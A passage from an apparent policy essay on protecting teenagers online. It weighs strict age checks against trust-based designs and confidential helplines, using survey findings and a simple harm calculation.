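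In Driscoll and colleagues' study, 16 of the 24 parents wanted the chatbot to refer a child to a person when it couldn't deal with something alone. Ten mentioned parents or family, and seven mentioned other support. Some suggested helplines or school counsellors because a child might not want to go to her parents.

A child who has got round an age check has another reason to keep quiet, because asking for help may mean admitting she broke a rule. DSIT identified children who had got round a check and had recently heard from an adult they didn't know, and asked them when the contact happened. Twenty-nine per cent said only after they got round a check, and 44% said both then and at other times. To report the contact, nearly three-quarters of them might therefore have to explain how they got onto the service.

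A platform could promise not to immediately close an underage child's account when she reports a threat, so that she can keep the evidence and stay in touch with her friends. But the platform would then knowingly have an underage user, which the law may not allow for long. An independent helpline has no account to close, so it avoids this conflict. Neither the platform nor the helpline should promise complete secrecy, since an adult who learns that a child's life is in danger has to act. A counsellor can explain this limit before the child says anything, which gives her more control than if an alert were sent without warning.

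### The teenagers whom trust may miss

Critics can argue that these designs work best for the young people who least need protection. A girl with kind parents and little to hide will keep her account linked and ask for help, but a boy determined to get onto a gambling site will unlink his account or make another, and a child with violent parents may trust no adult at all. The Dutch study supports this worry, because teenagers were telling their parents less while delinquency was rising.

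The evidence on hard-to-reach teenagers is mixed. In the recent Swedish cohort, parents' questions sometimes made things worse for teenagers with adventurous temperaments or poor relationships with their parents. But Tilton-Weaver and Marshall cite an American study by Laird and colleagues in which mothers' questions predicted less delinquency among young adolescents who doubted their parents' authority or spent a lot of time unsupervised. The results may differ because of the teenagers' ages or how parents asked. They suggest that trust can be useful with rebellious teenagers, but that more questions won't necessarily repair a bad relationship.

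Defenders of designs that rely on trust can reply that detection also fails with determined teenagers, and that it teaches them to hide. Australian parents' awareness fell after the ban, which fits this argument.

This reply is convincing only if secrecy does a lot of damage. Suppose 100 girls want to use a service on which strangers may threaten them. Under rules the girls helped to make, 40 use it, and 30 of those would tell a parent about a threat. Under a strict age check, only 20 get in, but they keep it secret, and only 5 would tell a parent. The check halves the number of users, but the number who would not tell a parent about a threat rises from 10 to 15.

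Let *h* be the average harm to a girl who would tell someone and *H* the average harm to one who wouldn't. The total harm is 30*h* + 10*H* under the shared rules and 5*h* + 15*H* under the strict check, so the shared rules lead to less harm only if *H* is more than five times *h*. That may be true of blackmail, which an adult can often help to stop but which can go on for months if the victim stays silent. It is much less likely for a violent video, since telling a parent afterwards doesn't undo having seen it.

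The reply also does little for a child with no adult she can trust. A default filter protects her whatever her parents are like. If the filter fails, she still needs someone to tell, and a confidential helpline may be the only one of the four designs that can reach her.
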